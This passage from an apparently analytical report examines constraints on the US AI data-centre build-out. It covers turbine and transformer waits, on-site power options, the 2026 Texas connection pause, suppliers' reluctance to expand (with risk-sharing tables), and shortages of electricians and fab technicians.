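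GE Vernova is expanding by adding machinery to its existing factories, partly funded by customers' down payments. Turbine makers have been wary of building new factories since an earlier boom ended badly. Equipment orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20% above those of late 2025, for machines that will arrive years later.

Only about 20% of the turbine capacity under contract is for data centres. AI companies could in principle get up to five times as much by outbidding all the other buyers, as they have done with memory and wafers. But most of those buyers are traditional customers such as utilities, and outbidding utilities would leave fewer turbines to supply the grid, which most data centres depend on.

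Sites also wait a long time for transformers. A site needs large ones to reduce a transmission line's high voltage to a level its equipment can use, and manufacturers build many of them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average US delivery times in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that connect power plants to the grid, or roughly two and a half to three years.

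GE Vernova's accounts suggest that the wait was still about that long in 2026. Its electrification division, which makes transformers, switchgear and other grid equipment, had $41 billion of unfilled equipment orders in July and expected revenue of about $3.9 billion in the next quarter. At that rate, filling the orders would take about 2.6 years. This estimate is crude because the revenue includes services and the orders include whole transmission systems whose delivery is planned to take years.

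Transformers can be shipped around the world, which helps a little. In the first half of 2026 GE Vernova took $800 million of US transformer orders that it will fill from its factories worldwide. It is also adding shifts and robots to make more switchgear, the equipment that switches and protects circuits. It shipped about 9,000 units of one common type in 2025 and plans to ship about 10,500 in 2026, 17% more. The company's orders from data centres are growing much faster, exceeding $5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

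### Ways round the grid

Developers can afford to pay a lot for faster power because electricity is a small share of their costs. In Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and buildings for a gigawatt cost about $6 billion a year, spread over their working lives. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost $0.53 billion at an assumed price of $60 each, or about 8% of the combined cost. The share is about 10% using the older figures in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, which are $20 billion for chips and $10 billion for the facility.

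The fastest option for a large site has been to burn gas next to the data centre. xAI did this with mobile turbines at Colossus, which opened within about four months. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power. Kern's examples are the Stargate campus at Abilene and a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid.

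Buyers who need power quickly can use machines smaller than the biggest turbines. GE Vernova also sells aeroderivatives, which are smaller turbines based on jet engines, and took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter. GE Vernova (2025) said in December that it was trying to get another 2 GW of output from its factory in Belfort, France, mainly by making an old 90 MW model that it considers a good stopgap until better power is available. Piston engines, like those in ships, are smaller still, and developers can install many of them at a site.

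Smaller machines burn more fuel for the same output. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a large modern plant that reuses its exhaust heat would spend about $25 on gas per megawatt-hour, and a small turbine that doesn't would spend about $40. For a gigawatt running all year, the difference is $130 million, which is a lot for a utility but only about 2% of the data centre's annual cost.

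An isolated site also needs spare machines. A 1,000 MW campus running on 90 MW turbines would need 12 of them to meet its full load, and 14 to keep meeting it with one under repair and another broken down. The site also needs air permits and a gas pipeline. Project Jupiter in New Mexico planned to avoid the grid, but its pipeline has held it up.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They cause less local air pollution than turbines, and a factory can make them as identical modules. In July 2025 the manufacturer Bloom Energy said it could power an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. That was a supplier's promise about equipment it was ready to make, and a buyer ordering several gigawatts would probably wait longer. Utility Dive (2025) reports that Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, has argued that fuel cells and mobile gas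 generators cost more than his turbines, both per megawatt and to fuel. He sells the competing product but is probably right about the purchase price, though price matters less to a customer who would otherwise wait until 2031.

Batteries let a site manage with a smaller grid connection by charging when demand is low and discharging at peak hours. They also smooth the sudden swings in demand that AI training causes. xAI installed about 150 MW of Tesla batteries in Memphis. Supplying 100 MW for four hours takes 400 MWh of storage, which would cost $100 million at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. That is less than 3% of the cost of a 100 MW data centre in Epoch's model. But batteries don't generate electricity, so they can't replace a power plant. A battery of this size would be empty after four hours and couldn't carry the site through several days of cold weather.

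Restarting a closed power plant is quicker than building a new one but still takes years. In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would reopen an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell the power to Microsoft. Constellation estimated the cost at $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. It first aimed to restart the reactor in 2028 and later moved the target to 2027. Very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. A restarted plant also feeds the public grid, so the customer still needs a grid connection and power lines at the data centre.

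The cheapest option may be for data centres to use less power when the grid is busiest. Grids are built for a few peak hours a year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates that US grids could take 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.25%, which is equal to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. For a gigawatt data centre that costs $6 billion a year, the lost computing would be worth around $15 million.

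Google signed agreements of this kind in 2025 with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. It can delay some AI training by a few hours without much harm, but companies that serve live users have less freedom. The Duke estimate also leaves out bottlenecks on particular lines, so 76 GW is an upper limit on what such agreements could achieve quickly. Large data centres in Texas now have little choice, because state law requires utilities to cut power to non-critical large customers connected after 2025 when a shortage forces the utilities to disconnect users, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

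### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited the projects in the queue. He wanted details of each project's owners, finances, power and water use, and effects on its neighbours. TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT postponed its first batch of studies, known as Batch Zero.

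ERCOT's queue had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. Its record demand is 91 GW, set in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that all the AI chips in the world draw only tens of gigawatts, so most of these projects can't be built soon. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Texas utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Developers can apply at several sites and build at one, much as chip buyers double-booked after the pandemic. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires developers who want 75 MW or more to disclose duplicate requests in the state, show that they control the site and commit money before ERCOT studies their request. This should discourage speculative applications. But the draft rules might also make speculators slow to leave the queue, because a developer who withdraws would get back only 20% of the remaining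 deposit, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Regulators may soften that rule.

Not all the time spent on the audit was wasted, because ERCOT had already planned to spot-check the 250 to 300 projects eligible for Batch Zero, whose requests total about 200 GW. Abbott's order brought those checks forward. The number of projects later rose to 465, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

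At first, developers could avoid the pause by generating all their own power or by building in one of about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid. Abbott largely ruled out the first option on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres as well, as Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports. A site with its own gas turbines needs an air permit from that agency. In October, however, campaign groups found that the agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency said it had suspended those permits, and it switched from its automated system to paper applications.

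The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after the order. The first data-centre permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site.

Grid connections took longer. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). That will be four and a half months after Abbott's order, and ERCOT will still have to carry out the Batch Zero study. There may also be another pause, because Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, has promised a moratorium once she takes office on 19 January.

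The pause has probably had little effect on computing capacity in 2026, because a project that still needs a grid study is unlikely to open within a few months. Work continued at sites that already had approval. Oracle told investors in September that it had received six of the eight buildings at Abilene. The effect is more likely to appear in 2028 or later, especially if uncertainty about future demand delays new power lines. Officials said in August that the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

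Other states may follow. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July. Developers can pay more for a turbine slot, but they can't pay to end a moratorium. Public opposition may grow if data centres push up household bills.

Outsiders will still find it hard to tell how much of the Texas queue is real. ERCOT will publish totals from the audit, but individual projects' answers only with their consent. By 3 December, 95% of projects had answered, and only six had said they were open to publication.

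### Does power limit the AI build-out?

Many analysts think electricity is the main limit on expanding computing capacity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, also from CSIS, emphasises how quickly a large data centre can get a connection. Evidence for the analysts' view includes the waits in Virginia, the empty buildings in Santa Clara and the sold-out turbine factories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also described electricity and powered buildings as a bigger problem than the number of chips a company has on order.

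The opposing argument is that a company spending tens of billions on chips will pay whatever it takes to switch them on. *The real bottleneck*, on the blog fullmetalresearcher, predicts that American power supply will be more flexible than pessimists expect, because gas and solar plants can be built quickly and buyers will pay a premium. The arithmetic supports paying a premium. Paying double for electricity for five years would cost an extra $2.6 billion per gigawatt, the same as leaving the servers idle for six months. Paying double is therefore worthwhile if it brings a site online more than six months sooner, even before counting lost revenue.

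CNAS's finding that chips became the tighter limit in 2026 also fits this view, although earlier power shortages may have held back chip orders.

This argument may hold for one buyer but not for all of them. A company can pay to get its turbines sooner, but that adds nothing to total supply unless the manufacturer makes more. Rystad Energy expects 72 GW of US data centres from plans for 2027 and 2028. If they received every turbine GE Vernova is likely to ship in those years, they would get about 46 GW, or 64% of what they need, with no spares and nothing left for other customers. Rival turbine makers, fuel cells, solar panels and spare grid capacity would have to supply the rest. They may well manage it, but this depends much more on how much factories can produce than on how much AI companies are willing to pay.

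Better data on idle equipment would help to settle the dispute. Chips should be sitting in storage if power is the limit, and powered halls should be empty if chips are. High rents for working chips could result from either shortage, because a working chip needs power. Vacancy in North American data centres was about 1% in mid-2026, which suggests that powered space was scarce too. But companies often lease space long before they fill it, so some of the leased halls may have been empty for lack of chips.

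It would also help to compare similar projects that started at the same time, some paying extra for on-site power and some waiting for a grid connection. If the projects with on-site power opened a year or two earlier at a modest extra cost, the need for electricity would mainly make expansion more expensive. If both groups were late because neither could get turbines or transformers, it would limit how fast capacity could grow. Counts of delayed projects can't show which is happening unless they also record the actual cause of each delay, since a developer who has run out of money or customers may prefer to blame the utility.

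How much electricity limits expansion could also depend on how long the boom lasts. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* models finance, hardware and electricity as possible limits, in scenarios where rapid growth after ChatGPT's release lasts two years, five years, or eight or more. A short boom would end before most of the turbines now on order arrived. In a long boom, the industry would use up the easy sites and spare grid capacity, so new power plants would matter much more.

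The evidence suggests that in 2026 chip supply limits the industry as a whole more than power does, while power determines where companies build and how much they pay. By 2028 power could easily be the tighter limit, because TSMC expects to open several new 3 nm fabs in 2027 and 2028, while a large turbine ordered from GE Vernova today won't arrive until about 2031. An early sign of this change would be a rise in the number of chips that cloud companies own but haven't switched on.

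## Why suppliers expand more slowly than their customers ask

Makers of chips, memory and gas turbines have more orders than they can fill, but they are adding capacity more slowly than their customers would like. CNAS reports that Elon Musk says he has asked TSMC, Samsung and Micron to "build more fabs faster", and TSMC has reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity. Expanding is risky for suppliers because a factory they pay for today will earn money only if customers still want its output when it opens.

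If a supplier builds a new fab and customers don't buy the chips they asked for, it can't get much of its money back. A $20 billion fab written off over five years costs $4 billion a year whether it runs or not. Running it would also add to the glut and push down the prices of the supplier's other products.

### A bet on demand three years away

Suppose a chipmaker can build a $20 billion fab in three years. If AI demand is still strong when the fab opens, it will earn $10 billion a year for five years, before counting the cost of building it. If demand has collapsed, it will earn only $1 billion a year. The company could also wait a year, by which time it will know which way demand is going, and build only if demand looks strong. It would then miss the first of the five good years. Leaving out interest, the profits are:

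| Decision | Demand holds | Demand collapses | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +$30 billion | −$15 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | +$20 billion | 0 | +$10 billion |

Customers are short of chips today in both cases, and building now is profitable on average. But waiting is more profitable, because avoiding a $15 billion loss is worth more than an extra good year. In general, the company should build now if

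*p × G > (1 − p) × L*

where *p* is the chance that demand holds, *G* is the gain from opening a year earlier and *L* is the loss on a fab nobody needs. Here *G* is $10 billion and *L* is $15 billion, so *p* has to be above 60%.

The threshold is higher if the loss would ruin the company. If a bust would also destroy an existing business worth $35 billion, *L* rises to $50 billion and the company needs to be 83% sure.

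Delaying expansion costs a supplier money, so it is worthwhile only if the supplier learns something by waiting. The delay costs more if a rival takes its customers in the meantime. TSMC has had little reason to fear this, but Terafab and Samsung could change that. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the company had "no intention to leave food on the table for others", according to Mint's *TSMC open to partnership with Elon Musk’s Terafab*.

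### Double ordering

Suppliers can't rely on orders to predict demand during a shortage, because buyers order more than they need. Suppose three buyers each need 40 chips a month, and the only supplier makes 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If each buyer orders 40, each gets about 33, so next time they all order 60. Each still gets 33, but the supplier now has orders for 180, and the shortage looks like 80 chips when it is really 20. If the supplier expands to 180, a third of its capacity will stand idle once buyers cancel their extra orders.

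Buyers can also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel the slower order, so both suppliers may expand to meet the same demand.

Between 2020 and 2023, chipmakers had too little capacity and then too much. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies expected a slump and cancelled chip orders. Demand soon recovered, but chipmakers had by then given the capacity to other customers. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and CNAS cites an estimate that this cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Chipmakers then expanded to meet orders that customers had inflated by double-booking, and ended up with spare capacity and large losses. SK Hynix alone had an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won (roughly $6 billion) in 2023. Another cause of the spare capacity was that many people had bought laptops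 and phones early in the pandemic and didn't need new ones.

AI data centres create a similar problem for chipmakers today. Developers have announced more than 200 GW of capacity worldwide, but TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts that they will add only a little over 100 GW in the next five years. A supplier that planned for every announcement could build about twice the capacity it needs.

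### Past gluts and the cuts of 2023

Memory makers have repeatedly gone through booms that ended in oversupply. High prices encourage them all to build at once, and the new fabs open together a few years later, often when demand is weaker. Prices can then fall very quickly because one company's chips are much like another's. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009, and Elpida of Japan went bankrupt in 2012. This history probably makes managers at the three remaining companies wary of expanding during a boom.

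Gas-turbine makers also built too much capacity around 2000. Deregulation had drawn new companies into American power generation, and they ordered turbines faster than the makers could build them. The makers expanded, and developers added roughly 200 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2005. But electricity prices fell, lenders cut back their lending after the energy trader Enron collapsed in late 2001, and developers cancelled many of their remaining orders, leaving the makers with too much factory space for years. Waits for turbines are long today partly because the makers are reluctant to repeat this.

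The last chip glut came at a bad time for AI companies. Suppliers cut investment just after ChatGPT's release, as hyperscalers began to spend much more. TSMC spent about $36 billion on new capacity in 2022 but only about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. The main memory makers also invested less in those two years than in 2022, according to CNAS.

TSMC's capital spending rose to about $41 billion in 2025. Its forecast for 2026 is $60–64 billion, up from $52–56 billion earlier in the year, according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The midpoint of the new range is about 50% above 2025 spending. TSMC says it is too early to give a figure for 2027, but Wallstreetcn reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion among analysts Bloomberg surveyed.

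EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) reports that TSMC's board approved about $146.6 billion of capital budgets in 2026. The approvals allow spending, much of it in later years, and the company can still slow down if demand weakens. Nearly half of the latest approval, in November, was for advanced chipmaking machines.

The extra spending will take time to increase output. TSMC's overall capacity has grown by only mid-single-digit percentages a year since 2024, according to The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State*, while its revenue grew by 35% in 2025 alone. The capacity figure includes older processes that AI chips don't use, so it understates the growth in capacity for AI chips. But the gap suggests that much of the revenue growth came from higher prices, more valuable wafers and fuller production lines.

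When an analyst asked Wei in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he replied that he was "also very nervous about it" and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure", CNAS reports. By June he was calling the year's growth "insane" and saying that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck", according to Wang.

### Sharing the risk

Customers and governments can make a supplier build sooner by reducing its loss in a bust or raising its gain from moving early. The table shows several of these remedies applied to the hypothetical $20 billion fab. The amounts are illustrative except for the 35% tax credit, which is the current US rate.

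| Remedy | Loss if demand collapses | Gain from building a year earlier | Confidence needed to build now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | $10 billion | 60% |
| Customers pay $2 billion in deposits | $13 billion | $10 billion | 57% |
| Customers guarantee earnings of $3 billion a year | $5 billion | $10 billion | 33% |
| Same guarantee, but customers pay only half of the shortfall | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
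| Customers own half the fab | $7.5 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| 35% tax credit | $8 billion | $10 billion | 44% |
| 35% tax credit that is about to expire | $8 billion | $17 billion | 32% |

ASML, SK Hynix and GE Vernova all take prepayments, which discourage customers from double ordering. But a deposit usually covers only a small part of what the supplier could lose, so it does more to reduce duplicate orders than to cover the cost of an idle factory.

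A larger prepayment doesn't guarantee success either. In 2013 Apple agreed to advance GT Advanced Technologies $578 million to equip a factory for sapphire phone screens, but didn't promise to buy any sapphire. GT couldn't make enough good sapphire and went bankrupt within a year. The money paid for furnaces, but GT still had to master the process and bear the risk that Apple wouldn't buy.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't take delivery. This can greatly reduce the supplier's loss when a bust leaves its plant idle, provided the customer can still pay. Makers of solar panels signed many such contracts in the 2000s, during a shortage of polysilicon, their main raw material. When polysilicon prices crashed, several buyers tried to get out of their contracts. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld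 to pay its supplier, Hemlock, $793 million, but SolarWorld became insolvent the following year.

The same thing could happen in AI, because a collapse in demand would hurt chipmakers and their customers at the same time. A guarantee from Microsoft or Google, which have other profitable businesses, is worth much more than one from a young AI developer. In November, TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 聯合新聞網's *驚喜！台積電董事會拍板五議案、季配息拉升至9元 認購OpenAI特別股*. These investments are small compared with TSMC's capital spending, but they slightly increase its exposure because they would lose value just as its fabs lost orders.

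Buyers can also pay for the production line itself, as Epoch AI says customers have reportedly offered to do for SK Hynix. SK Hynix already has plenty of cash, but the offers would shift losses to the customers if the line isn't needed. SK Hynix would still bear some risk, because in a glut the extra line would help keep down the prices its other fabs get. Paying for an EUV machine also doesn't move the buyer up ASML's queue.

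This kind of financing has worked before, but slowly. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion and gave it another €1.4 billion for research into EUV and larger wafers. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume around 2019, and they gave up on the larger wafers.

Terafab might become a newer example. According to Lianhe Zaobao, independent journalist Tim Culpan reported in October that the most likely arrangement was for TSMC to own and run a Texas fab while SpaceX or Terafab took a stake and committed to buying its output. Neither company has confirmed this. The purchase commitment would probably matter more than the stake. An equal partner takes half the loss but also half the gain, so the required confidence in the table stays at 60%. A stake helps most when the supplier couldn't survive the whole loss.

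### Subsidies

The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offers chipmakers grants and a tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Unlike a customer's guarantee, the credit keeps its value if AI demand collapses, but it expires at the end of 2026. TSMC's possible Texas campus depends on an extension, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*. The article puts the cost of each fab there at $20 billion or more, and a 35% credit on that amount would be worth at least $7 billion.

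Wei has said, however, that TSMC chooses its sites for its customers and "not because of subsidies", according to TweakTown's *TSMC chairman says US fabs are already fully booked into 2027*. He has some support from the fact that TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, then a $12 billion project, two years before the CHIPS Act became law. Its plans there have since grown to $265 billion, and AI demand is the most obvious reason. Trade policy may also have played a part, since the last $100 billion came only a few months after a trade deal between the United States and Taiwan, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

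The credit may therefore do more to change where TSMC builds than how much it builds. Some of the money only makes up for the higher cost of working abroad. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years. A fab in Texas that replaced one in Taiwan would not increase the world's supply of chips, and it might open later than the Taiwanese one would have.

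### Checking the customers' building sites

TSMC also tries to find out for itself how much of the demand is real. In October 2026 The Register reported that TSMC was sending staff to the United States to check on data-centre construction and whether the sites would have electricity, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*. On that month's earnings call, Wei said the reports so far were good and that cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC also plans capacity with its customers and its customers' customers.

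TSMC told investors that it takes account of cloud companies' capex, finances, construction and power supply, and still finds more demand than it can meet (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). 박 also says TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, but ServerNews says the company avoided a direct answer.

Site visits are a good defence against double ordering, because a developer can't easily fake a finished building with a substation. They are much less useful for predicting a collapse in AI demand. If TSMC starts a fab now, it will sell most of the output after 2029, to data centres that nobody has started to build. A site visit also can't show whether AI services will earn enough to pay for the next data centre.

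### Costly delay or sensible protection?

CNAS blames suppliers' caution for much of the present shortage, since AI chip production depends on how much a few companies invested several years ago. There is a good economic reason to expect these companies to invest less than their customers want. A 3 nm wafer that earns TSMC about $20,000 might provide enough good dies for 20 AI processors, which would earn the chip designer $600,000 at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The designer also has to pay for memory and packaging, but it still loses far more than TSMC does when a wafer is missing. TSMC would bear most of the cost of an idle fab. Customers could give TSMC more reason to expand by paying more for wafers or guaranteeing to buy them.

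TSMC's capex cuts in 2023 and 2024 were easier to defend at the time than they are now. A new Taiwanese fab begun at the start of 2023 would have opened around early 2025, when TSMC's 3 nm lines were still only about 70% full, so it would have had little work at first. It would have been full by the end of that year, and the investment would have paid off, but TSMC could not have known this in 2023. Merely keeping capex at its 2022 level for two more years would have added about $12 billion in spending, less than the price of one fab in Texas. To avoid the 2026 shortage, TSMC would have had to expand aggressively during a slump.

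AI demand could also still collapse. Asian chip shares fell sharply in October 2026 as investors worried about rising interest rates, calls to slow AI development and whether AI companies could finance their plans. Wei said TSMC was being "prudent" in its plans for 2027, although the weakness he mentioned was in consumer markets. If a bust bankrupted one of the three big memory makers, AI companies would have even fewer suppliers in the next boom.

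Caution probably matters less at TSMC now than it did in 2023, because the company is spending about twice as much and chipmaking machines are scarce. It still matters in memory, where SK Hynix plans to return far more cash to shareholders than it will spend on new capacity in 2026. SK Hynix couldn't quickly spend all of that cash on fabs, but it could probably commit to building more of them if customers signed more long-term contracts.

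## Construction workers and factory technicians

A company that expands needs people to build the new site and then run it. Among the building trades, electricians and pipefitters take the longest to train, at four to five years. Few projects have to wait that long, because apprentices work while they learn and experienced crews can travel. When construction of data centres and fabs booms, most of the extra workers therefore come from other projects at first.

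### How long each job takes to learn

American electricians usually spend four or five years as apprentices, doing about 2,000 hours of paid work a year and taking classes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. The bureau's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* gives the same range for pipefitters, who install the pipes that carry cooling water, gases and chemicals.

Apprentices are useful long before they qualify. If a contractor with 100 qualified electricians takes on 50 apprentices who each do half as much work as an electrician, the crew's output rises by 25% in the first year, minus the work the electricians lose to supervising. The contractor can't repeat this many times, because each apprentice needs a qualified person nearby.

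Welders can learn the basics in months, but they need more practice to make the exceptionally clean joints that a fab's gas pipes require. Clean-room installers have no standard training route, but a reasonable guess is 18 to 24 months, which Deloitte says is the typical time to develop qualified craft workers in general.

In a working fab, equipment technicians maintain the machines and process technicians watch for problems with the wafers. TSMC's *Technician Apprenticeship Program* takes 12 to 18 months for either job. Northern Arizona University's *Process Technician apprenticeship program (PTAP)*, which provides classes for TSMC's apprentices, gives a length of two years, with 4,000 hours on the job. AZ Big Media reports that TSMC also pays for much shorter courses, including a five-week one for equipment technicians. But these courses guarantee graduates only an interview, so they still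 have to learn most of the job at work.

| Job | Usual training time | What can speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 4–5 years | Credit for military or construction experience |
| Pipefitter | 4–5 years | Little, but apprentices can work under supervision |
| Welder | Months for the basics, longer for high-purity pipe | Training for one type of joint |
| Clean-room installer | Roughly 18–24 months | Recruiting from related trades |
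| Equipment or process technician | 1–2 years | Short courses before starting work |
| Equipment engineer | Four-year degree, then training on the machines | Transfers from existing fabs |

### How many workers a site needs

The Stargate campus at Abilene needed more builders than planned. In May 2025 its developers expected a peak of nearly 5,000, according to Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* (2025). By September Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 on site every day. In November Crusoe gave a figure of 7,000, according to McNevin's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

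Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will be about six times as large as Abilene but should need only slightly more workers at its peak. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a peak of 7,500 workers for 5 GW of computing equipment, or 1,500 per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 824 MW of computing equipment, so it needed about 8,500 workers per gigawatt. Abilene probably needed more per gigawatt mainly because Crusoe built all eight buildings within about two years, while Meta can spread its work over a longer period. The Energy Mag's *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center to 5 GW* (2026) reports that Meta already expected more than 5,000 workers when it planned only 2 GW.

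| Site | Size | Workers at construction peak | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0.8 GW of computing equipment | About 7,000, achieved | 300 to 1,700, estimates |
| Hyperion | 5 GW of computing equipment | 7,500, expected | About 1,000, expected |
| TSMC Arizona | Two fabs under construction in 2023 | At least 12,000, achieved | 6,000 for three fabs, planned |
| Intel Ohio | Two fabs | 7,000, expected | 3,000, planned |

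The low estimate of Abilene's permanent staff comes from Construction Owners. Oracle's high estimate includes a planned expansion nearby. The low estimate is closer to Meta's figure of about 200 people per gigawatt.

Once it opens, a fab needs far more staff than a data centre. TSMC's and Intel's plans imply 1,500 to 2,000 people per fab, although a company's first fab at a new site may need more. TSMC's first Arizona fab employed 3,000 people, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US*. By 2026 the company had more than 3,500 staff in Arizona, some of whom were presumably preparing for the second fab.

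Fabs also take a lot of labour to build. Workers at Intel's Ohio site had logged more than 10 million hours by October 2026, when they installed the first fab's first major structural truss, according to JobsOhio. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, that is more than 5,000 person-years. Most of the construction and all of the machine installation were still to come.

Companies often announce many more "construction jobs" than there are workers on site at any one time, because they count everyone who works on a project at some point. TSMC expects the $100 billion expansion it announced in March 2025 to create 40,000 such jobs over four years, TrendForce reports. If workers stayed for a year on average, about 10,000 would be on site at a time.

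### Is there a national shortage?

A rough calculation suggests that the United States has enough electricians in total. If Abilene had an average of 4,000 workers for two years, its 1.2 GW of total capacity took 8,000 worker-years, or about 6,700 per gigawatt. Rystad's forecast implies that US developers will finish about 25 GW a year on time in 2027 and 2028, which would take roughly 167,000 workers at that rate. If a quarter of them do electrical work, that would be about 42,000 people, equal to 5% of the country's 821,000 electricians.

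Many of these people already work on data centres, so the extra demand is smaller. But new power plants, transmission lines and fabs also need electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 72,700 openings for electricians a year from 2025 to 2035, roughly nine in ten of them to replace people who leave the trade.

Pay data up to May 2025 don't suggest a severe national shortage either. The median electrician earned $63,190 a year at that point, only 1.3% more than a year before, while the median for all occupations rose by 3%. These figures exclude overtime, which matters on data-centre sites, and an influx of low-paid apprentices would hold down the median. The figures also predate the large spending increases of 2026.

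Contractors nevertheless report a lot of trouble finding workers. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81% of firms with openings for electricians found them hard to fill, more than for any other craft. Labour shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, according to their responses, down from 45% a year earlier, while 29% blamed electrical equipment for delays.

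That survey covers all kinds of construction, and only 28% of the firms had worked on a data centre in the previous year. Those firms' most common difficulty was finding workers or subcontractors. But across all firms, 37% had cut their workforce by at least 5%, and 34% had expanded it by at least 5%. Demand is weak in some parts of the industry, so data-centre builders can recruit workers from those parts.

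Forecasts from Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade group, are a poor measure of the shortage. The group predicted that construction would need 439,000 more workers in 2025, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. The industry added 14,000 jobs that year, according to Texas Contractor's *Construction Added Just 14,000 Jobs in 2025, Lost Jobs in December* (2026). If the forecast had been right, employment should have grown by about 220,000 even if half of the predicted need was to replace retiring workers. A lack of applicants may explain some of the gap, but weak demand probably explains more. The group now forecasts a need for 349,000 workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026).

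The shortages are probably worst where data centre projects cluster. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) finds that projects concentrated in hubs such as Virginia and Texas are straining local suppliers and raising costs. The firm expects data centres to make up only 4.5% of all US construction by 2030, but a contractor who needs 1,000 electricians in one small city may still struggle to find them.

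In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics published the best-known forecast of demand for chip workers. They predicted that the US chip industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. It is too early to test this fully, but some of the expected jobs have come late. Intel has delayed its Ohio fabs, which it originally planned to open in 2025, and it cut more than 20,000 jobs worldwide in 2024 and 2025. But the forecast came before TSMC's biggest expansions in Arizona, where the company expects to employ 12,000 people once six fabs are running. The shortage may therefore arrive later than predicted, and it could be concentrated around Phoenix.

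### The dispute in Arizona

TSMC blamed the delay to its first Arizona fab on a shortage of skilled installers and sent more workers from Taiwan in 2023, saying this phase required "skilled expertise", according to Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction*. TSMC said they would stay for a limited time and wouldn't affect the 12,000 workers already on site or its hiring of Americans.

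Arizona's building unions rejected this account. They said their members had the necessary skills, accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour, and asked Congress to block about 500 visas. They also complained that TSMC didn't enforce safety rules properly, which the company denied. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement on training, safety and local hiring that still let TSMC bring in foreign specialists.

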